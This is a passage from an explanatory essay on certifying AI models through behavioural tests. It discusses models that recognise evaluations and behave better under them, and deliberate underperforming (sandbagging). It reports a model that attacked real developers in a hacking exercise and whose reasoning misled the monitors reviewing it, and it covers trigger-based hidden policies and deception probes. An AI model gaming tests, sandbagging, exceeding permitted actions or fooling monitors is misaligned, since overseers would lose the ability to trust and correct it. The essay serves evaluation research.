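The gap may be smaller than it looks. Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have attacked more often with more room. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

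The earlier audits may simply have left out the situation in which Mythos 5 differed from its predecessor. This explanation doesn't require the model to have recognised the audits and behaved well for the auditors. The laboratory test of Volkswagen's diesel cars had both faults, because it covered few driving conditions and the car could tell when it was being tested. More varied tests can fill a gap in coverage, but if a model recognises all of them as tests, adding more of the same kind doesn't help.

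In a UK AISI evaluation of whether models would sabotage safety research, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously. UK AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

### Deliberate underperformance

A car that recognises an emissions test has to perform better than usual to pass, but a model can pass a test of dangerous abilities by performing worse. If it deliberately gives wrong answers about viruses or holds back from exploiting a security flaw, its developer may conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. It is a particular concern where a lower score counts as evidence of safety, as in the EU code's rule for models similar to a safe one.

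Suppose a reference model solves 44% of a set of hacking tasks and the candidate solves 20%. The candidate may be less able, or it may be scoring below its ability. A tester can train both models briefly on a few dozen solved examples and test them again on new tasks. If the reference rises to 46% and the candidate to 50%, the candidate probably had the ability already, since a few dozen examples couldn't have taught it that much. If the candidate stays near 20%, its low score becomes more credible, although the training may have failed to bring out an existing ability. Neither result shows whether the developer or the model caused any underperformance.

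### Scenarios from real use

The closest equivalent to a road test is a test built from real work. The retailer could replay logged conversations instead of writing artificial ones. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar, starting from the summary of a real run. OpenAI has used its internal coding traffic to simulate deployment and forecast bad behaviour.

Using real material in a test reduces the distance $\delta$ between test and deployment inputs, as the harm-rate bound requires. If the candidate and reference behave alike on such a test, and nobody can tell its inputs from real ones, including a detector at least as good as the candidate, the result carries over to deployment with little loss.

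For an agent that takes actions, only the start of the scenario can come from real use. When the retailer's model looks up an order or issues a refund, somebody has to invent the response, and each invented response may introduce an inconsistency. The AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra from the main analysis of the July incident because the model recognised simulation too often for the researchers to trust the results, and they are trying to make their simulations more realistic. A newer model may recognise a simulation that last year's model did not, so a certifier would have to measure detection again for each candidate.

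### Tests that differ only in a cue

A paired test measures the effect of awareness directly. The tester writes two versions of each task that differ only in a cue that the model is being tested, such as a sentence identifying the conversation as part of an evaluation. If the tester assigns the versions at random, the cue must have caused any consistent difference in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic found a difference of this kind when it questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident. The model more readily admitted that its actions might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The AISI's clarifications also changed only part of the situation, but that part included facts about the target as well as signs of a simulation.

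For an argument from a trusted reference, the tester should run both versions on both systems. In this invented example, the figures are rates of harmful replies:

| | With the test cue | Without the test cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1% |
| Candidate | 1% | 4% |

A certifier who tested only with the cue would find the two systems equivalent. Without the cue, the candidate is four times as harmful as the other system, and comparing the columns shows that the cue caused the difference.

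When the columns match, the conclusion is narrower. By the earlier calculation, showing that a cue changes a 1% harm rate by less than half a percentage point takes about 6,800 conversations in each version, or fewer if the same prompts appear in both. Even then, the tester has ruled out only a large effect of that one cue. If the version without the cue still looks like a test in some other way, the model may recognise both versions as tests and behave equally well in both. Testers should also check how often the model identifies the version without the cue as a test.

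### Changing the model's internal state

Testers with white-box access can try to alter the model's recognition of a test instead of the test itself. They record the model's internal activations on many prompts, some that look like tests and some that look like real use. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction in activation space that may represent "this is a test". They then subtract that direction from the activations while the model works on a task and see whether its behaviour changes.

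If the candidate still matches the reference after this change, a certifier has some reason to think the original match didn't depend on recognising the test. If harmful behaviour rises, awareness of the test may have been suppressing it, but the intervention may also have damaged something else, such as the model's general caution. Testers can check for this by subtracting other directions of the same size. If those raise the harm rate just as much, the increase is not evidence about awareness.

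Customers also won't use the altered model, so its harm rate doesn't estimate the rate in deployment. The method also depends on finding the right direction. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations in the PyPI case, it found only weak signs that the model's statements about simulation might not match its internal state, or might express more confidence than that state reflected. An outside auditor with black-box access couldn't examine the activations or alter the model in this way.

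### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a system in deployment avoids the need to imitate deployment in a test. Like the retailer's trial on 1% of live conversations, it gives the most direct evidence of non-inferiority, but only once the candidate is in use. It also misses behaviour triggered only by rare situations, and any harm that the monitor does not detect.

Such failures happen even when a company knows roughly what to look for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests, and missed some relevant ones. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber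 test* reports that the AISI has reviewed about 40,000 of its own old transcripts.

Some monitors can also be misled by the reasoning of the model they watch. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents. The filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and a filter for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. But the monitors that read models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A certifier who counted the incidents these monitors reported would have recorded none for the most worrying of the three models.

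The July attack failed because a member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI observes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and it is now building monitors that can block a model's actions during a test.

### When the reference recognises tests too

These checks are usually aimed at the candidate, but an earlier model used as the reference may also recognise tests. On Anthropic's measure, awareness of a test influenced a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts and 43% of Mythos 5.2's. If a developer used the older model as the reference for the newer one, and both behaved well in the same audit, some of the agreement could come from a shared ability to recognise audits. Similarly, a new Volkswagen with the same test-detecting software as the previous year's car would have matched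 its emissions in the laboratory.

If the retailer trusts its old model because of a year of real conversations, the model's ability to recognise tests doesn't undermine that trust. But it makes comparing the old model with its successor under test less informative, because the old model may reply differently in tests than it did in those conversations. The retailer can check by comparing the old model's test results with its deployment logs for similar requests. If they differ, a successor that matches the test results has matched the wrong behaviour.

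If the reference's record contains only earlier tests, there are no such logs to check against. In the AISI's tests, for example, Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would ordinarily make it an attractive reference. But those runs covered only 100 different scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its improvement in the replayed incident may come partly from suspecting a test of alignment. A successor could match its perfect score because it is similarly restrained or because it also suspects a test.

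## Three proofs about what passing a test can show

The laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars and Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 both missed harmful behaviour that appeared elsewhere. Three papers from 2026 prove that such failures are possible whenever a behavioural test leaves out some of what happens in deployment. Each proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that gives the same or nearly the same test results. In an argument from a trusted reference, the safe system would be the reference and the unsafe one would be a candidate that passed the test.

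### Situations that the test never produces

Liu considers an evaluator who puts an agent through a fixed procedure and reads the transcripts. Suppose deployment contains situations that the procedure never produces. An unsafe agent could copy a safe one in every situation that the evaluator can produce, and fail only in the others. The two agents would then be equally likely to generate any given test transcript. Running the procedure a million times wouldn't help, because the evaluator would only measure more precisely the behaviour that the two agents share.

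For example, the retailer's tests might never include a customer who pastes in somebody else's card details. Two successors could then have test transcripts that look the same, even though one would refuse to use the card and the other would charge it.

If the evaluator reaches the dangerous situation occasionally, with probability $t$ per test, Liu proves that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/t$ tests. The reason is that the transcripts carry no information until at least one test reaches that situation. After $n$ tests, the chance of this is $1-(1-t)^n$, and the evaluator's chance of failing the unsafe agent can exceed the chance of failing the safe one by no more than that. An evaluator who wants to catch the unsafe agent 80% of the time, while wrongly failing the safe one at most 5% of the time, therefore needs

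$$1-(1-t)^n\ge0.75,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln4}{t}\ \text{approximately}.$$

For a situation that comes up in one test in 10,000, that is about 14,000 tests. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour at least once needs more:

| How often a test sets off the behaviour | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
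| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

These numbers depend on the tester recognising the behaviour as harmful on sight. A single sighting is also weak evidence of how often the behaviour will occur in use.

Some industries require failure rates far below any in the table. *Bounding the Black Box* gives the aviation standard for a critical function such as flight control as at most one failure in a billion operating hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single system. Aviation regulators also require developers to keep a traceable record of how they built the software, so the regulators' confidence doesn't rest only on watching it run.

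### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how accurately a tester can estimate the harm rate in deployment. He considers a safe system and an unsafe one that behave differently only on certain inputs, which he calls triggers. Triggers make up a share $t$ of test inputs and a larger share $d$ of deployment inputs. One of his examples is a car that testers rarely drive in snow but a customer drives only in a snowy region.

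Let $L$ be the difference between the unsafe system's harm rates on triggers and on other inputs. If the tester draws $n$ inputs at random from the test distribution, then whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

$$\frac{dL}{4}(1-t)^n.$$

The deployment harm rates of the two systems differ by $dL$, so an estimate on the wrong side of their midpoint is off by at least $dL/2$. With probability $(1-t)^n$ the tests contain no trigger, and the tester then cannot tell the systems apart. The chance of an estimate on the wrong side, averaged over the two systems, is therefore at least $(1-t)^n/2$.

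Suppose one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, half of deployment inputs are triggers, and the unsafe system does harm on every trigger but nowhere else. Its deployment harm rate is 50%, while the safe system's is zero. After 1,000 tests, the bound on the tester's error is $0.125\times0.905\approx0.11$, or 11 percentage points. The same assumptions support a stronger bound of about 23 points, because a tester who has seen no trigger can do no better in the worst case than guess 25%, which is 25 points off whichever system is being tested. After 30,000 tests, the chance of having seen a trigger reaches 95%, and the 11-point bound falls to 0.6 points.

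The result is much weaker for a tester who chooses each input based on earlier replies. Srivastava's bound is then $\frac{tL}{4}(1-nt)$, or about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers, which is 22 conversations in a million. To hide the triggers from this tester, the proof scatters them at random over all possible inputs, but customers then hit them as rarely as the tester does. For a trigger to be common in deployment and still hidden from a tester who can try any input, the people or systems supplying the deployment inputs have to know something the tester doesn't. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box test can tell some altered models from clean ones.

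### Models that respond to signs of a test

Santos-Grueiro adds a signal, such as the wording of a prompt, that gives a model some information about whether it is being tested. He proves that if two policies behave alike throughout a test with the signal present, no analysis of the test results can determine which one the model follows. A pass therefore shows only that the model follows one of the policies that comply under this test. Some of these policies comply everywhere, and others comply only when they receive the signal.

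He illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a grid of 100 squares while avoiding lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails always mark the safe bridge. In deployment, half of the layouts have none. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees too few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 times in each setting:

| Agent | Failures under test | Failures in deployment |
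|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Better statistics wouldn't have caught the second agent. The two agents' test results are so close, and the sample so large, that they would pass even an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 percentage points.

Santos-Grueiro also tested a version of the language model Llama-3.2-3B that gives the label "refuse" when its prompt announces an evaluation and "comply" when the prompt announces deployment. With the standard announcements, the model gave the intended label every time on questions it had not seen. When he reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases.

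He interprets that drop as a change of policy in about 84% of cases, which seems too strong. Two thirds of the outputs contained neither label. Of the 960 that contained one, 959 were "refuse", whichever setting the prompt described. So rewording mostly stopped the model from switching labels with the setting, rather than reversing which label it gave in each. A tester who had varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong. The experiment does show that a small modern model can pass perfectly under one fixed signal and do something else under another. Because the labels were harmless, it doesn't estimate how often models switch to dangerous behaviour.

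Even models that nobody built to switch behaviour can be sensitive to wording. *Bounding the Black Box* cites a study in which minor changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

A second result in the same paper is more encouraging for certifiers. Let $I$ be the *mutual information*, in nats, between what the model observes and whether it is in a test or in deployment. It is zero if the model's observations reveal nothing about which setting it is in. If the two settings are equally likely, the total variation distance between the model's actions in them is at most

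$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

A model can't treat a test differently if it has no way to recognise one. But the bound is useful only if the leak is tiny. To keep the difference in behaviour below one percentage point, the leak $I$ must be no more than 0.00005 nats. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) also describes test cues as information that leaks to the model, but doesn't claim that anyone can measure the leak directly or eliminate it.

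### Possible models and likely ones

All three proofs show that an unsafe twin could exist, but none estimates how often ordinary training produces one. Srivastava acknowledges this and describes his systems as worst cases that typical trained models need not resemble.

The difference matters because a certifier rarely starts from ignorance. Suppose a certifier estimates, from experience with similar models, that 1% of candidates have a dangerous behaviour of this kind. Tests that never reach the behaviour leave the estimate at 1%. If one test in 10,000 would reveal it, 1,000 clean tests lower the estimate to 0.9%, and 30,000 lower it to 0.05%. After 1,000 clean tests, nearly all of the certifier's confidence still comes from the original estimate.

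The proofs also allow a system to do almost anything outside the test. If an engineer knows that a sensor's response is a straight line, two measurements determine it everywhere, but if the response could be any function, no number of measurements determines its value at an unmeasured point. Trained networks fall between these extremes, because training favours some functions over others.

Santos-Grueiro considers the objection that training favours simple policies and would therefore avoid ones that depend on test signals. He answers that standard training methods were enough to produce his Llama model. His result shows that such policies are easy to reach when somebody wants one, but not that developers will reach them by accident. The evidence from Mythos 5 is more worrying because nobody set out to make it attack people more often than its predecessor.

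*The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers who think that unrealistic examples obviously don't apply to current models how they know that. Any answer would have to draw on something besides the test results, such as how developers trained the model or how earlier models behaved in use.

### When the tester has deployment data

Srivastava's black-box testers may not use any data from deployment, and his most alarming numbers depend heavily on this restriction. In the example with an 11-point error, half of all deployment inputs are triggers, so a tester with five random deployment inputs would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one trigger. The assumption that testers have no deployment data fits the retailer badly, because it has millions of logged conversations, but fits a new product with no users much better.

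The same restriction makes Srivastava's comparison with white-box testing uneven, because he lets only the white-box tester use deployment data. That tester has a probe, which reads the model's internal activations and flags triggers. Suppose the probe catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs. His theorem then guarantees an estimate of the deployment harm rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 45,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs. A black-box tester with access to the same deployment data could get an equally good estimate by running the model on about 740 deployment inputs and counting the harms. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to obtain deployment data, but not much reason to look inside the model.

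OpenAI has tried to use such data before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying earlier users' conversations through a new model and counting several kinds of bad behaviour in its replies. In the study of GPT-5.4, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for a method based on deliberately challenging prompts.

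A simpler forecast, based on a trusted reference model, is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. OpenAI also compared its simulation with this forecast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For behaviours whose rates changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the simulation came closer to the true rate in 8 of 11 cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because tossing a coin for each case would do at least as well 11% of the time if the cases were independent. The forecast of no change was also bound to do poorly on behaviours chosen because their rates had changed. The results still suggest that replaying conversations with a new model provides information about it that its predecessor's record doesn't.

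Old logs can't settle everything, because a situation may be rare in last year's conversations and common in next year's.

### What could supply a bridge assumption

A certifier needs a bridge assumption to get from a test result to a claim about deployment. Liu lists several possible sources for one: expanding what the tests reach, restricting how the system can behave, and using trusted evidence that isn't behavioural. Each has drawbacks and leaves something uncovered.

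Expanding the tests works best when somebody already suspects a problem. If the retailer is worried about pasted card details, its testers can put them in one conversation in ten instead of the usual one in 10,000. If the details always trigger the bad behaviour, the testers then need 29 tests instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. This doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

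Restrictions can cover some of those. Ordinary software outside the model could block any charge to a card that isn't registered to the customer. The retailer then doesn't need to know whether the model would attempt such a charge. In Srivastava's formula, this restriction reduces $L$, the extra harm that a trigger can cause. If $L$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the 11-point error becomes about a tenth of a point, even though the tester has learned nothing new about the model. The certifier still has to check that the software works and that the model can't bypass it.

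In a staged release such as the retailer's 1% trial, a problem that affects half of all customers will appear almost at once. The trial would have to run for about 300 days before a harm that occurs once in a million conversations had a 95% chance of appearing. It also does not test conditions that arise only later, such as the Christmas rush or a change in refund policy.

After release, a company can monitor whether its assumptions still hold as well as whether harm has occurred. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea for conventional software. Before release, engineers prove that a component works correctly as long as its surroundings behave in a stated way. After release, a monitor checks that the surroundings behave that way. The engineers also have to verify the monitor, because the software that delivers inputs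 may change the format of those inputs, and an alarm might then not correspond to a real violation.

The retailer could similarly measure the share of live conversations that are unlike any in its tests, and stop relying on the test results if that share passed 2%. This might give a warning before anyone was harmed, but it would require a reasonable measure of how similar conversations are.

Certification assumes that customers use the same model the evaluators tested, a basic assumption that certifiers can easily overlook. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and standard access were generally not enough to confirm this. Auditors can check it when the weights are public, but for a closed model they usually have to trust the provider.

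Even the right model is only part of what a company deploys. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of scoring a model's outputs on fixed inputs and treating the score as evidence of alignment in deployment. The retailer's model comes with instructions, access to customer accounts and a refund system, any of which could change what it does.

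A certificate could at least state its assumptions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a lower limit on reliability, together with its assumptions and scope. The scope specifies the model version and the mix of tasks, so the certificate does not cover an upgraded model. Under that definition, the retailer couldn't extend the old model's certificate to its successor. The retailer would need a new certificate whose listed assumptions included whatever made the comparison between the two models informative.

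### The proposal to look inside

Trusted non-behavioural evidence could come from the model's internals, but researchers disagree about how much certifiers should rely on it. Seth and Sankarapu think some safety claims require it. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments for governing AI, and compared the evidence each seems to assume with the access that independent verifiers have. In each of their seven main cases, verifiers had too little access to check every claim. The comparison involves a lot of judgement, and they checked only four of the instruments against the primary legal text.

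They want laws to separate claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, from bounded claims that behavioural tests can support. They also propose adding internal evidence to the voluntary testing that developers already allow before release. In a pilot scheme, a developer would support a claim about its model with three kinds of evidence:

- A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, has to predict whether a prompt will bring out the behaviour in question.
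- *Activation patching* changes or disables parts of the model's internal activity to find out which of them the behaviour depends on.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An independent verifier would repeat all three on a fixed computing budget, inside secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed to reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They describe the full scheme as aspirational for models with 405 billion or more.

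The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of held-out examples. The paper's example is the claim that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The absence of hidden objectives can't be checked this way, which affects the paper's main argument. Verifiers could learn from the pilot how to reproduce internal evidence, but it wouldn't yet let them verify the claims that behavioural tests can't.

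### How reliable the internal methods are

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study with some of the best published results for probes. Linear probes distinguished honest responses from strategically deceptive ones with detection scores between 0.96 and 0.999. They caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is still a problem when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of the retailer's million daily responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them would find 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The probe could help select responses for closer inspection, but an alarm alone would be poor evidence against a model.

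Probes also read activations on particular inputs, so testers still have to reach the dangerous situation unless the hidden behaviour leaves a trace beforehand. Such traces can exist. In the oracle-matching experiment, the altered model kept an ability that its outputs no longer revealed. Seth and Sankarapu describe a reasoning model whose internal tendency to refuse, as measured by probes, fell sharply partway through its reasoning, before it began its answer. But a probe trained on known examples of deception may miss a kind that works differently. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5's activations, for instance, was inconclusive.

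*Sparse autoencoders*, which are meant to separate a model's activations into meaningful features, have performed worse than linear probes on practical tasks in several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite, and in one case no better than random baselines. Seth and Sankarapu also report a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. The teams with the tools had access that outside verifiers rarely get.

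Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal methods are not mature enough to close the gap alone. Their pilot uses three kinds of evidence that are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. If the combination can't be made reproducible, they would rather governments ask for narrower claims than accept a weak substitute.

### Authorising a use instead of explaining a model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous paper under review, takes the opposing side, though it doesn't respond to Seth and Sankarapu directly. It argues that permission to deploy a system should depend on *calibrated verification*. Authorities would approve the system for a particular use if outsiders could check it, the operator monitored it, someone was accountable for it, affected people could challenge its decisions, and the authority could withdraw permission.

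The argument starts from how societies treat human experts. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes and the power to stop a surgeon, and they don't require a theory of her thinking before letting her operate. *The Open-Box Fallacy* adds that AI systems are too uneven for general approval. In one experiment, management consultants worked better with AI on many tasks, but on a task beyond the system's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it. So a candidate that matches a reference on one task may not match it on a similar one.

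All six conditions have to hold, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Meeting all six would be demanding in practice. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a review of 692 AI medical devices in which only 62 had documents describing a prospective study to monitor the device after release.

The paper also uses evidence about a model's internals to argue against relying on them. In a clinical setting, the gap between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it was 53 percentage points. Finding information inside a model evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone can make the model act on it. But for an auditor, the same result supports looking inside, because the model contained hazard information that its outputs did not reveal.

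The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu don't ask governments to require internal evidence. *The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and objects only to making it a condition of every deployment.

They still disagree about what to do when nobody can rule out a hidden objective. Calibrated verification seems adequate for the retailer because its model has a narrow job, customers will complain about wrong refunds, and the company can reverse most of those refunds and switch the model off. It is much less reassuring for a model that could help someone build a weapon or break into other organisations' systems, because withdrawing permission afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

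The comparison with surgeons is also weaker for such a model. A hospital can learn a lot about a surgeon from an examination partly because long experience with other surgeons has shown what the results predict. A certifier has far less experience of this kind with a new model, and the model may detect that it is being examined.
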